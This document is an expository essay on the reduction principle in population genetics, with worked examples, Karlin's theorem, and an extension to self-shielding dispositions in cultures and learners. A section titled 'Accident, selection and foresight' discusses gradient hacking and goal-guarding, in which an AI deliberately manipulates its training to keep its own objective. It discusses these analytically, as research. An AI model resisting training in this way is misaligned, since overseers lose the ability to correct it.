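# The reduction principle and dispositions that lower their own rate of revision

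## The question and the ideas it needs

The reduction principle is a result in population genetics, the mathematical study of how a population's genetic make-up changes over generations. It concerns genes that alter inheritance itself, such as a gene that makes mutations rarer. In a population near equilibrium under constant selection, a new gene of this kind spreads if it uniformly lowers the rate of mutation, recombination or migration, and disappears if it raises that rate. Marcus Feldman found the pattern in 1972 in a model of recombination, and Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017), in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination*, proved it for all three processes in one framework.

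The argument requires things that come in types, make more of their own type at different rates, and sometimes change type, but it does not require DNA. Learned dispositions may meet these conditions. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, which learning or transmission can keep or change. Examples are a trader's habit of selling early, a village's custom of marrying within the village, and a trained program's tendency to ask before it deletes a file. A disposition's revision rate is the chance per round that it turns into another disposition, where a round may be a generation, an act of teaching or a step of training.

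Some dispositions are self-shielding, meaning that they lower their own rate of revision. One example is a custom that includes the teaching that nobody should question customs. Altenberg (2012) counts the cultural transmission of traditionalism among the cases that the reduction principle covers. Does being self-shielding alone cause a disposition to become common? A disposition can be very hard to remove and still be rare, because it seldom arises or because few people imitate its holders. Working out when a lower rate of change is an advantage requires a little genetics.

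### One population with two types

The analysis in *Evolution under Stochastic Transmission* (Heinrich-Mora and Feldman, 2025) is built on a model of a very large population of simple organisms of two types, A and a. The fitness of a type is the relative number of offspring it leaves. Type A has fitness 1 and type a has fitness 1 − s, so s measures how much worse a does. Selection is the change in the population that follows from this difference. Mutation is a change of type between parent and offspring. A fraction u of the offspring of A are type a, and no offspring of a are type A.

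Write q for the share of the population that is of type a. The mean fitness is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − s) = 1 − sq.

Each round, selection multiplies the share of A by 1/(1 − sq), which is above 1 as long as any a are present, because A does better than average. Mutation then multiplies the share of A by 1 − u. The share stops changing when these two effects cancel, which happens when 1 − sq = 1 − u. So at equilibrium the share of a is q = u/s, and the mean fitness is 1 − u.

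With s = 0.2 and u = 0.05, a quarter of the population is type a and the mean fitness is 0.95. Among 1,000 individuals, 750 are A and 250 are a. They leave offspring in the proportion 750 to 200. One in twenty of the 750 then mutates to a, which makes the proportion 712.5 to 237.5, again three to one. Selection removes a exactly as fast as mutation produces it, a state geneticists call mutation-selection balance. This balance exists only if u is smaller than s. At a mutation rate of 0.2 or more, selection in this example could not remove a fast enough, and A would vanish.

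The load is the amount by which mean fitness falls below the fitness of the best type, here 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. It equals the mutation rate and does not depend on s. Doubling s to 0.4 halves the share of a to one eighth, but each a then reduces fitness twice as much, so the load is still 0.05.

Lee Altenberg's dissertation, *A Generalization of Theory on the Evolution of Modifier Genes* (1984), put much of this theory into general form. He describes selection as a change in number and mutation as one case of "transformation", a change in kind. In the example, mutation undoes part of the effect of selection each round, and the load measures how much. Mutation also supplies the raw material on which selection works, which is the role textbooks often give it.

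### Genes that change only the rate

Now suppose that the organisms carry a second gene, with variants M1 and M2. The mutation rate from A to a is 0.05 in carriers of M1 and 0.02 in carriers of M2. The second gene has no other effect, so an A with M2 survives as well as an A with M1 and leaves as many offspring. Such a gene is a modifier, a heritable trait that has no effect on fitness itself but changes the rate at which other traits alter when they are passed on.

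Selection can still favour M2, because M2 is inherited with A more often than M1 is. Of 1,000 offspring of A parents, 50 are of the inferior type if the parents carry M1, and 20 if they carry M2. The inferior offspring leave fewer descendants, so the variant they carry declines with them. M2 therefore spreads with A over the rounds, although it does not directly contribute to A's success. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, call this indirect selection, whereas direct selection acts on a gene through its own effect on the carrier. Hitchhiking is the older name for a neutral gene becoming more common because it is inherited with a favoured one.

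Selection often acts on real modifiers both directly and indirectly. Weinreich and colleagues point out that in some RNA viruses, a copying enzyme that skips proofreading may replicate the genome faster, which helps every carrier directly, whatever effects its errors have later. Similarly, if a disposition that lowers its own rate of revision also earns more reward, its spread is not evidence that the lower revision rate is itself an advantage.

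Altenberg found in his dissertation that indirect selection on a modifier can be about as strong as the load is large. The geneticist Sewall Wright had held that any small side effect of the modifier on fitness would outweigh indirect selection. Altenberg's result also implies that when there is no load, a modifier that makes transmission more faithful has almost no selective advantage.

A population made up entirely of M2 carriers would have a load of only 0.02, but this does not explain why M2 spreads. Samuel Karlin and James McGregor proposed in 1974 that a new modifier increases whenever the population would be fitter with the modifier established throughout. Later work found counterexamples, including models of recombination. *Modifier Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, draws the general lesson that knowing what would be best for a population does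 not show that evolution can get there. Theorists therefore test for invasion by putting a few copies of the new variant into an established population and calculating whether its share grows.

Everything so far assumes that M2 stays with the A's it has preserved. Linkage is how reliably a modifier and the trait it affects pass to the same offspring. In an organism that copies its whole genome, linkage is complete, so a modifier stays permanently with the genes it has affected. Sexual reproduction involves recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes, which can put the modifier in one offspring and the mutated gene in another. The chance of separation per generation ranges from 0 to one half.

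When the recombination rate is one half, a modifier is only briefly associated with the mutations it causes. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* (Saeidi, Sella and colleagues, 2026) studies mutators, which are modifiers that raise the mutation rate. With free recombination, a mutator stays with each new mutation it causes for two generations on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...). The selection against it is therefore roughly twice the number of harmful mutations it adds per generation, times the fitness reduction from each. In the paper's figures for humans, about 8% of mutations are meaningfully harmful and each of those reduces fitness by 0.0005, so a mutator that adds ten mutations per generation has a disadvantage of only 0.0008. In an asexual line, the mutator would stay with the harmful mutations it caused, and their effects would keep accumulating.

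With a self-shielding disposition, the selected trait and the modifier are the same thing, so nothing can separate them. This complete linkage seems to give the disposition the best possible position. The standard theory does not cover this case, though, because revising the disposition also removes the shield, whereas M2 survives when A mutates to a and remains in the inferior type. Altenberg's dissertation mentions types that control their own transformation, such as a mutator gene that mutates itself. Altenberg warns that this would profoundly change the outcome and mostly leaves such types out.

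### What corresponds to what

According to Altenberg, a piece of information about an organism must meet two conditions to take part in evolution. The organism's parents must determine it, and it must either affect fitness or help determine the types of the offspring. Where an animal lives and what a person has learned at home can both meet these conditions. One of the dissertation's examples, adapted from data of Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, is religious preference. Two Catholic parents had Catholic children with probability 0.81 and children of some other or no listed preference with probability 0.19. The 0.19 is a revision rate for a trait that is not inherited through genes.

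Dispositions can also compete inside a single learner. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought rewards. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it acts, and these probabilities correspond to shares in a population.

| Genetics | Dispositions copied from agent to agent | Dispositions within one learner |
|---|---|---|
| Gene variant | Disposition that an agent holds | Disposition that competes for control of behaviour |
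| Share of the population | Share of agents with the disposition | Probability of acting on it |
| Selection | Copying at unequal rates | Reinforcement |
| Mutation | Revision while teaching or copying | Revision through exploration or further training |
| Modifier | Shield that passes on with the disposition | Shield that blunts the effect of training on the disposition |

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sorts correspondences like those in the right-hand column into identities, exact reductions supported by a theorem, and mere similarities of form. By this classification, the correspondence between selection and reinforcement is a strong one. Under a simple rule called cross-learning, an action that has just earned a payoff between 0 and 1 gains probability in proportion to the payoff, at the expense of the other actions. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin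 proved in 1997 that as the steps of this rule become very small, behaviour follows the replicator equation, the standard equation of selection, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The match is looser for the larger learners in common use. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same expression for policy gradient, a widely used training method, but there it gives the change in the parameters behind the probabilities, not in the probabilities themselves.

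The analogy with learning is weaker for mutation. Garrido-Merchán reports a theorem for one variant of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and chooses better ones more often. A setting called the temperature governs how much the learner explores, and in the limit of small steps, exploration adds a mutation-like term to the replicator equation. This term pulls the actions towards equal probability with a strength that depends on how unequal their probabilities currently are, whereas mutation in the model of A and a has a fixed chance u.

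No theorem supports the last row. Temperature is a property of the whole learner, and no single action has its own lower temperature. A shield would count as a modifier inside one learner only if dispositions differed in how easily training changes them, and if that difference persisted with the disposition from step to step. Whether it does is an empirical question about each system. Copying between agents is the safer interpretation, because something does pass from one agent to the next.

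### Accident, selection and foresight

A disposition can resist revision for quite different reasons, and the reduction principle speaks to only one of them.

A disposition may resist revision by accident. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats the tendencies inside an AI as patterns that gain or lose influence through training, gives an example. Many models probably finish training without learning certain unintended ways of collecting reward, although training would have favoured them, because the models never tried them. The old behaviour therefore stays. Resistance can also come from a system's structure. Goertzel (2026), in *Goals That Grow Back*, describes goals spread so widely through a system's memories and habits that they regrow after their explicit statement is deleted. Goertzel wants engineers to build this in deliberately, but it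 might also develop as a by-product of long practice.

Resistance may also result from selection. This requires that variants of a disposition differed in their revision rate, that their copies inherited the difference, and that over many rounds the variants that changed less left more copies because they changed less. The reduction principle describes this process, which requires no foresight. Critics of theories of evolving mutation rates have long objected that a population cannot anticipate which changes it will need. Weinreich and colleagues answer that it does not have to, because indirect selection responds to the good and bad variants that a modifier has already produced.

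Finally, an agent may foresee a revision and act to prevent it. *Gradient Hacking* describes an AI with its own objective that deliberately manipulates how training updates it, probably to keep that objective. Such an attempt may fail. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an altruist who spends a million years stacking bricks while a machine reshapes the altruist's mind for the task. He doubts that the result would be the same altruist, only better at stacking bricks. The reduction principle does not address these cases, because it includes no agent that plans. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a similar gap in its own approach, which leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives.

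The three can look identical from outside. If a disposition survives every attempt to train it away, an observer learns that its revision rate is low but not why. The three can also combine. For example, an agent might invent a shield by foresight, and selection might then spread it among copies of the agent. The principle could then apply to the spread but would not explain the invention.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

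A theorem establishes what must happen when its premises hold. The UBC notes list five premises for the reduction principle: the selected genes are at equilibrium, selection is constant, mating is random, survival does not depend on sex, and only one feature of transmission varies at a time. The notes also point out that the models, taken at face value, imply that transmission should evolve to be perfect, which it never is. So some premise regularly fails in nature, and mathematical work on the exceptions can show which failures reverse the result and which only slow it down. Neither the theorem nor the work on exceptions can establish whether a given school, market or training run meets the premises.

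Microbes provide a test in real populations, which are finite and seldom quite at equilibrium. In the longest-running experiment, twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* have been adapting to the laboratory for more than 73,000 generations. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* uses DNA sequence data from successive points to trace how their mutation rates evolved. The populations are strictly asexual, so a modifier stays linked to the mutations it causes. Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so experimenters can also vary linkage, as in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*. Such experiments can show whether indirect selection is strong enough to matter and in which direction it acts. They are less informative about self-shielding, because a bacterium's DNA-repair genes are separate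 from most of the traits they preserve.

Evolving computer programs and trained networks are closer to the case in question, because in them a disposition can be its own shield against revision. An experimenter can measure how easily a disposition changes, copy or train the system for many rounds, and see whether variants that resist change become more common. But the experimenter also chooses the rule for copying and reward. If a shield spreads under that rule, the experiment shows that such spread is possible. Further evidence would be needed to show that ordinary training or teaching works by a similar rule.

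## The proof that lower mutation rates spread near equilibrium

Suppose the population of A and a has reached mutation-selection balance. Every member carries the modifier variant M1, under which A mutates to a at rate u1, so the mean fitness is 1 − u1. A few carriers of a new variant, M2, then appear, and in them A mutates to a at rate u2. Reproduction is asexual, so linkage is complete and M2 stays in the line where it arose. Whether M2 spreads depends on what happens in one generation to the A's that carry it.

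Selection acts first. An A has fitness 1 and the average member of the population has fitness 1 − u1, so selection multiplies the frequency of these A's by 1/(1 − u1). Mutation then turns a fraction u2 of their offspring into a, which multiplies the frequency by 1 − u2. The combined effect is

growth factor = (1 − u2)/(1 − u1).

A rare type's growth factor is the number by which its frequency is multiplied each generation. The type invades if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Here the factor is above 1 exactly when u2 is smaller than u1. For the A's that carry M1, the factor is 1, as it must be at equilibrium.

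With u1 = 0.05 and u2 = 0.01, the factor is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. If A's with M1 initially outnumber A's with M2 by 10,000 to 1, the two lines of A's are equally common after about 223 generations. The calculation remains exact when M2 is no longer rare, because the population's mean fitness, which then rises, affects both lines equally and cancels out of their ratio. A modifier that raises the mutation rate to 0.10 has a factor of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, so its line of A's halves roughly every 13 generations.

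The fitness disadvantage s of type a does not appear in the formula, because the load at equilibrium does not depend on s. But the formula holds only if u1 is smaller than s, since otherwise no A's remain for M2 to preserve.

Selection against a drives the process, even though s does not affect its speed. With s = 0.2, one in twenty members of a settled M2 line is type a, compared with one in four M1 carriers, so average fitness is 0.99 in the M2 line and 0.95 among M1 carriers.

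M2 also has to arise in an A to spread. It has one chance in four of arising in an a instead. Because a never mutates back to A, M2's line would then have a growth factor of 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, and would disappear.

### Why the advantage shrinks

Each modifier that spreads reduces the advantage available to the next. Once M2 has taken over, the load is 0.01 instead of 0.05. The table shows three successive modifiers that each cut the mutation rate to a fifth. The last column gives the time the new line of A's takes to grow from 1 in 10,000 until it is as common as the old one.

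| Old rate | New rate | Growth factor | Generations to equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.042 | 223 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.008 | about 1,140 |
| 0.002 | 0.0004 | 1.0016 | about 5,750 |

A modifier gains the largest advantage by stopping mutation completely. Its growth factor is then 1/(1 − u1), the fitness of the best type divided by the mean fitness. Altenberg and Feldman (1987), in *Selection, generalized transmission and the evolution of modifier genes*, identified differences in fitness at equilibrium as the force behind the evolution of neutral modifiers. As the load approaches zero, this advantage disappears, so any small direct effect of the modifier on fitness comes to decide the outcome.

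If agents copy dispositions roughly as organisms inherit genes, a shield can likewise gain in this way at most what the line that holds the disposition currently loses through revision. Where revision does little damage, indirect selection for a shield is weak.

### Any number of types

One-way mutation between two types is a special case. Karlin and McGregor suggested in 1974 that the result might change if inferior types could mutate back to superior ones. A high mutation rate would then repair some of the damage it causes.

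Suppose that a mutates to A at the same rate as A to a, and that s is again 0.2. With a mutation rate of 0.05, the population settles at 80% A and 20% a, with a mean fitness of 0.96. Among 1,000 individuals, the 800 A's leave 800 offspring for every 160 that the 200 a's leave. One offspring in twenty changes type, so 40 offspring of A's become a and 8 offspring of a's become A. In an M2 line with the same proportions of A and a but a mutation rate of 0.01, these numbers would be 8 and 1.6. The line would avoid 32 harmful mutations and miss 6.4 beneficial ones, so it would have 25.6 more A offspring.

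A theorem that Karlin published in 1982 shows that the bargain is good for any number of types and any pattern of change among them. As Altenberg (2018), in *The Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Linear Variation in Genetic Transmission*, restates it, Karlin's Theorem 5.2 concerns the family of matrices, or tables of numbers,

M(m) = (1 − m)I + mP.

If the fitnesses in a further matrix D are not all equal, then the leading eigenvalue of M(m)D falls as m rises. The symbols have the following meanings:

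- m is the chance that an offspring undergoes a change event, such as a mutation.
- P contains the probabilities of each outcome when the event occurs. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that the offspring of a type j parent becomes type i. The theorem requires that every type can eventually give rise to every other.
- I is the identity matrix, which stands for faithful copying. M(m) therefore describes offspring that are faithful copies with chance 1 − m and follow P with chance m.
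- D has the fitnesses of the types on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D applies selection, and multiplying by M(m) then applies the changes of type.
- The leading eigenvalue, also called the spectral radius, is the factor by which a whole line grows each generation once the proportions of the types within it have settled.

A modifier that alters only m multiplies the probability of each change between types by the same factor. Altenberg calls this uniform scaling "linear variation."

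In the example with back mutation, P simply swaps the two types, and D contains 1 and 0.8. The eigenvalues are then easy to calculate:

| Mutation rate m | Leading eigenvalue | Growth factor among residents with m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.042 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.938 |

At a mutation rate of 0.5, an offspring is equally likely to be either type, whatever its parent was, so the line grows at the unweighted average of the two fitnesses. Selection then has no lasting effect on the make-up of the line.

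The reduction principle for complete linkage follows directly. At equilibrium, the residents' leading eigenvalue equals the population's mean fitness. A rare M2 line differs from the residents only in m, with the same fitnesses and the same pattern P. Its growth factor is its leading eigenvalue divided by theirs. This ratio is above 1 if its m is lower than theirs and below 1 if its m is higher. The proof holds for any number of types, strength of selection or pattern of mutation. In his dissertation, Altenberg used the theorem to rule out Karlin and McGregor's suggestion about back mutation, at least for tightly linked modifiers that scale all changes uniformly.

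### Why more mixing lowers growth

At equilibrium, changes of type undo each generation's gain from selection. In the example with back mutation, selection raises the mean fitness from 0.96 to about 0.967, and mutation lowers it back to 0.96. *The Evolution of Dispersal in Random Environments* (Altenberg, 2011) traces this idea to the geneticist Ronald Fisher and applies it to animals that move between places as well as to genes that mutate. If better places hold more animals, an animal that moves at random will usually end up somewhere worse.

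This intuition about numbers can fail when a small good area lies inside a large poor one, because most of the animals may live in the poor area, and many moves will then be improvements. Karlin's theorem still applies, because it concerns the growth of the whole line and does not require the best type to be the most common.

The proof turns on a formula for the slope of the leading eigenvalue ρ as m rises:

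slope = (ρ − Σ pᵢDᵢ)/m.

Here Dᵢ is the fitness of type i, and pᵢ is the share of the line's distant descendants that come from present members of type i. In the example at m = 0.05, A's make up 80% of the population but are the ancestors of about 95% of its distant descendants. The average fitness weighted by these shares is 0.990, while ρ is 0.960, so the slope is negative, at about −0.61.

Karlin proved that the weighted average exceeds ρ whenever the fitnesses differ. He used a formula that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan had published in 1975. With the weights pᵢ held fixed, the formula gives ρ as the minimum of a certain expression. Karlin found an input for which this expression equals the weighted average and showed that the input does not give the minimum, so the weighted average must be larger than ρ.

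### The mean fitness principle and its failure

The pattern was known long before anyone had a general proof. Fisher asserted in 1930 that selection would tend to reduce recombination between two genes on the same chromosome when each reverses the other's advantage. Motoo Kimura confirmed this in 1956 for a chromosomal change that stops recombination. In 1967 Masatoshi Nei introduced the design that later models share, in which a third, neutral gene controls recombination between two genes under selection. Nei analysed the model only in part.

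Feldman gave a complete analysis in 1972 for three forms of selection. He found that when some combinations of gene variants are more common than chance would predict, a new modifier invades only if it lowers recombination. The reason, according to the UBC notes, is that recombination breaks up good combinations when the fittest chromosomes carry A1 with B1, or A2 with B2. A modifier that prevents this is more often inherited with the fittest chromosomes.

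Karlin and McGregor obtained similar results for mutation and migration but explained them differently. Their mean fitness principle, that a rare modifier spreads if and only if it would raise the population's mean fitness, agreed with every result known at the time. Altenberg showed in his dissertation that the principle must hold in an asexual population with constant fitnesses. In such a population, the modifier whose line has the largest leading eigenvalue takes over, and that eigenvalue becomes the population's mean fitness.

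Recombination allowed a test between the two explanations. In 1975 Karlin and Carmelli published a case in which less recombination would lower mean fitness. Under the mean fitness principle, a modifier that reduces recombination should fail in that case. Feldman, Christiansen and Brooks showed in 1980 that such a modifier spreads anyway, and they were the first to call reduction a principle. According to *Modifiers of mutation-selection balance*, changes in mean fitness or load sometimes predict how a modifier will evolve, but they can be misleading when the modifier can recombine away from its effects.

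People who learn several dispositions from different teachers may mix them in new combinations, much as recombination mixes genes. A tendency to pass on combinations intact could then sometimes spread even if it lowered average success, so its spread would not be evidence that the group does better with it.

Kimura had proposed another general rule in 1960, that modifiers evolve to minimise the genetic load. He offered it as a premise without deriving it. In his dissertation, Altenberg conjectured a narrower version, limited to modifiers that do not themselves change in transmission.

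### From special cases to a general proof

In 1986 Uri Liberman and Feldman proved the reduction principle for modifiers of mutation and recombination with any strength of selection and any degree of linkage. They allowed only two variants of each selected gene, because their method required explicit solutions, which become unmanageable as the number of types grows.

Altenberg had already taken a different approach in his 1984 dissertation, describing only how the modifier changes the chances of passing from one type to another, not how each process works. In this form, models of mutation, recombination and migration all lead to matrices of the kind in Karlin's theorem. Karlin had developed the theorem to study how migration between subpopulations affects the survival of genetic variants. Altenberg notes the irony that Karlin had found the mathematical basis of the reduction principle without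 realising it.

Altenberg and Feldman published the general framework in 1987. It covered any number of gene variants, but it required either complete linkage or a modifier that stops change altogether. They conjectured that the result holds for any amount of recombination between the modifier and the selected genes.

Recombination reduces the advantage of M2 in a sexual version of the example with A and a. Suppose that mutation again runs only from A to a, and that each M2 carrier mates after selection with a random resident. Offspring that inherit M2 inherit their A or a from either parent with equal chance, and M2 then sets their mutation rate. With u1 = 0.05, u2 = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the growth factor of M2 drops from 1.042 to about 1.012. The factor now also depends on the strength of selection. With s = 0.1 it is only about 1.004, because recombination often separates M2 from an a before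 selection has removed that a. Without recombination it would still be 1.042.

Altenberg argued that recombination should weaken the modifier's association with the fitter types but not reverse it, because recombination only blends the types found alongside the new modifier with those in the rest of the population. But Karlin's theorem does not apply directly, because recombination replaces part of the faithful copying that I represents. In a proof that first appeared in 2009, Altenberg rewrote the recombination model in Karlin's form by replacing P with a different matrix. This matrix can have negative numbers on its diagonal, which cannot be probabilities, so he first had to extend Karlin's theorem to such matrices.

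The extended theorem gives the direction of selection for any degree of linkage, but less information about its strength. With complete linkage, a larger cut in the mutation rate always gives a larger advantage. With recombination, the proof shows only that every cut gives some advantage and every increase a disadvantage. Altenberg conjectured that larger cuts are also better with recombination but could not prove it.

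According to Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman, the case of many gene variants with arbitrary linkage still had no general proof in 2017, and their unified framework provided one.

### The assumptions

The proof describes a particular kind of population, and each part of the description is a possible point of failure when the subject is a set of dispositions:

- The population is very large, so chance plays no role. In a real population, a single A with M2 and a growth factor of 1.042 founds a lasting line only about 8% of the time, if numbers of offspring follow the usual random (Poisson) pattern.
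- The population is near equilibrium when the new modifier appears.
- Selection is constant. The fitness of a type does not change over time or with how common the type is.
- Rates are fixed. Each variant of the modifier causes the same rate of change in every generation.
- The modifier scales all chances of change uniformly. It cannot block harmful changes and let useful ones through, as a more selective kind of revision might.
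- The modifier itself passes to offspring unchanged and without bias, and it has no direct effect on fitness.

The versions for sexual populations also assume random mating, no relevant differences between the sexes, and non-overlapping generations.

The example with A and a doesn't depend much on being near equilibrium, because the ratio between the two lines of A's changes by a factor of (1 − u2)/(1 − u1) each generation even when the share of a is far from its equilibrium value. The assumption matters when types better than A are possible but have not yet appeared, since a line with a higher mutation rate may produce one first and spread with it. At equilibrium, selection has already sorted the types the population can readily produce, so further change would mostly undo that sorting. For dispositions, the assumption would fit a long-settled trade better than a new one in which people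 are still discovering what works.

Altenberg acknowledges that uniform scaling is unrealistic. It requires the modifier to control the only process that changes the selected genes, and that process can act at most once per generation. In real organisms, mutation and recombination act together, and a single genome may mutate in several places. A modified form of the principle still holds under some departures from uniform scaling. In *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, Altenberg (2011) found a boundary for genes at many sites, each with its own mutation rate. The boundary depends on all the rates, and new combinations of rates survive if they fall below it.

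A self-shielding disposition violates the last assumption in the list, because revising the disposition also removes the shield. Whether such a disposition spreads therefore requires a separate calculation.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even when all its assumptions hold, the general theorem applies only to the growth of a modifier that is still rare. In the asexual example, we can follow the ratio between the two lines until one replaces the other, but models with recombination allow other outcomes, including populations in which several variants of the modifier coexist.

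Karlin's theorem also takes the new modifier as given and does not explain how modifiers arise. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A population is internally stable if it returns to equilibrium after a small shift among the types it already has, and externally stable if new types cannot invade it. A population at mutation-selection balance can be internally stable for a very long time, even though a modifier with a lower rate could invade, because no such modifier has arisen. Repeated invasions would move the rate towards zero, but only if each new modifier lowers the rate further and the population has time to settle between invasions. The supply of such modifiers depends on the physical machinery of copying in organisms and, for dispositions, on how people or programs learn.

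## From genes to dispositions: what a shield gains and what it can cost

In his dissertation, Altenberg applied the reduction principle to culture with a short model of what he called "traditionalism". Each person in the model has two traits that are passed on by teaching. One is an ordinary cultural trait, such as a way of farming, which affects its holder's survival and the number of children a couple has. The other is a degree of traditionalism, which has no effect on survival or fertility and affects only how faithfully children copy the ordinary trait.

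A generation runs as follows:

1. People mate at random, and couples leave more or fewer children depending on the ordinary traits of both partners.
2. Each child identifies with one parent, and chance decides which.
3. The child takes on that parent's degree of traditionalism.
4. With probability 1 − m, the child also copies that parent's ordinary trait. More traditional parents have a smaller m.
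5. With probability m, the child instead acquires a trait that depends in some way on the traits of both parents.

The last step deliberately allows any rule for the new trait, provided the rule is the same in traditional and untraditional families. Altenberg had in mind that children often react against their parents in religion, politics and personality, so the new trait need not resemble either parent's.

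Mates come at random from the whole population, so all families face the same fitnesses and the same rule in step 5, and they differ only in m. Karlin's theorem therefore applies. Altenberg's Result 3.31 is that the most traditional type present takes over. The other types can at best hold their share, and only in special cases where some traits never give rise to certain other traits.

Suppose there are two ways of farming. Each partner in a couple has a factor of 1 for using the better method or 0.8 for the worse, and the couple's expected number of children is proportional to the product of their factors. Children who do not copy toss a coin to choose a method. If m is 0.10, one child in twenty uses a different method from the parent it identifies with. This reproduces the earlier example with back mutation and a mean fitness of 0.96. A family line with an m of 0.02 then grows by a factor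 of 1.032 per generation relative to the rest.

The result assumes that the differences in fitness last. Traditionalism gains nothing once both methods do equally well. The result also assumes that parents pass on traditionalism itself faithfully and without bias, which Altenberg calls a most important assumption. If the children of traditionalists sometimes reject traditionalism, the proof no longer holds. Finally, it assumes that a child takes both traits from the same parent, which amounts to complete linkage. Someone might instead learn respect for tradition from a grandmother and farming from a neighbour, which would weaken selection on traditionalism much as recombination weakens selection on a modifier gene.

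### A disposition that protects only itself

In Altenberg's model, a traditionalist's child who ends up with the worse farming method is still a traditionalist. But revising a disposition that shields itself from revision also removes the shield.

This makes the calculation simpler. Let S be a rare disposition with fitness w, and let its shield be perfect, so that every copy of S is again S. While S is rare, the mean fitness of the population is still that of the residents. Each round, the share of S therefore changes by

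growth factor = w / mean fitness.

S invades if and only if its fitness, w, exceeds the population's mean fitness. The residents' revision rates matter only through their effect on that mean, so the criterion does not require uniform scaling or any particular pattern of revision. If the shield is imperfect and a fraction v of S's copies turn into something else, S's growth factor is w(1 − v) divided by the mean fitness.

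In the population of *A* and *a* with a mean fitness of 0.95, a perfectly shielded *A* has a growth factor of 1.053. The growth factor of *a* is 0.84 with or without the same shield, so even perfect protection does not help a disposition that leaves too few copies.

However, S only has to be better than the average to spread, not the best. With a fitness of 0.97, it has a growth factor of 1.021. As S spreads, the mean fitness rises towards 0.97, and the growth factor of A falls from 1 to 0.95/0.97, or 0.979. A dies out even though it is the fittest disposition in the population, because one in twenty of its copies turns into a.

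Altenberg (2013), in *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection*, reached the same conclusion about universes, using the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis that they reproduce through black holes. A type of universe that passes on its laws more faithfully can displace a type that has more offspring. Altenberg inferred that a feature that looks poorly designed for reproduction may have a role in inheritance. Similarly, a disposition that does worse than a known alternative may be common because it is rarely revised.

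The criterion also assumes that S spreads only through its own copies. If other dispositions keep turning into S, S can be present without meeting the criterion. For example, if S has a fitness of 0.93, too low to invade, but one in a thousand copies of A turns into S, then S settles at just under 4% of the population.

If all dispositions are equally fit, this inflow is enough for S to take over, because S gains holders and never loses any. If 1% of the holders of other dispositions switch to S each round, S makes up half the population after 69 rounds. Altenberg's modifiers cannot accumulate this way because nothing turns into them. Selection plays no part in this, so anyone who sees a shielded disposition becoming common has to rule out a steady inflow before attributing its spread to the reduction principle.

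### How much a shield can cost

Shields usually have drawbacks. People who refuse to listen to critics miss some good advice, and a program that guards its settings uses time to do so. If a perfect shield lowers the fitness of A from 1 to 1 − c, the shielded A invades as long as 1 − c exceeds the mean fitness, which means c must be less than the load.

At a revision rate of 0.05, the load is 5%. A shield that itself reduces growth by 3% has a relative growth factor of 0.97/0.95, or 1.021, and spreads. One that reduces growth by 7% has a factor of 0.93/0.95, or 0.979, and its share halves about every 33 rounds.

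Altenberg found the same limit for separate modifier genes. A modifier that stops all change can still spread with a direct disadvantage as large as the rate of change, but no larger. The disadvantage can reach this maximum when change runs only from better to worse. When a turns back into A as often as A turns into a, again at a rate of 0.05, the mean fitness is 0.96, and a shield can spread only if it lowers fitness by no more than 4%.

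The largest disadvantage a shield can have and still spread shrinks as shields become more common. In the table, A can be revised to a but not the reverse, and the shields that have already spread had no disadvantage.

| Resident revision rate | Largest cost of a perfect shield | Largest cost of a shield that cuts the rate to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.0% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.16% |

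Once a perfect shield has taken over, another perfect shield can replace it only if it reduces fitness less. A perfect shield that reduces fitness by 4% could have invaded the original population, growing by a factor of 0.96/0.95. But once one that reduces fitness by 3% has taken over, the mean fitness is 0.97 and the 4% shield declines. A perfect shield that reduces fitness by 1% can still replace the 3% shield.

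The size of the load also depends on how much a shield covers. Altenberg points out that mutation rates are tiny for a single gene but can approach one per generation for a whole genome, so selection can be strong on a modifier that acts on the whole genome. Suppose a person has 100 dispositions, each with a revision rate of 0.0005, and harmful revisions multiply in their effects. A perfect shield for one disposition can lower fitness by at most 0.05% before its drawbacks outweigh its benefit, but the limit rises to about 4.9% for a perfect shield that covers all 100. By this reckoning, selection can favor a general stubbornness despite drawbacks that would rule out a disposition that protects only itself.

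### Revision that aims at improvement

An obvious objection to applying any of this to learning is that mutations occur regardless of whether they help, whereas people revise their dispositions because they hope to do better, and teachers correct pupils for the same reason. A shield against improvement ought therefore to be a handicap.

In one example, two dispositions have fitnesses of 1 and 0.8. Each round, half of all holders reconsider, and 90% of those who reconsider end up with the better disposition, whichever they held before. So each round, a holder of the worse disposition has a 45% chance of switching, and a holder of the better one has a 5% chance. The population settles with about 92% holding the better disposition and a mean fitness of 0.983.

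A rare new line whose members reconsider with a probability of only 0.1 has a leading eigenvalue of 0.993, so its growth factor is about 1.010 and it spreads. A line with a full shield on the better disposition grows faster still, with a factor of 1.017. A line with a full shield on the worse disposition has a factor of 0.81 and quickly disappears.

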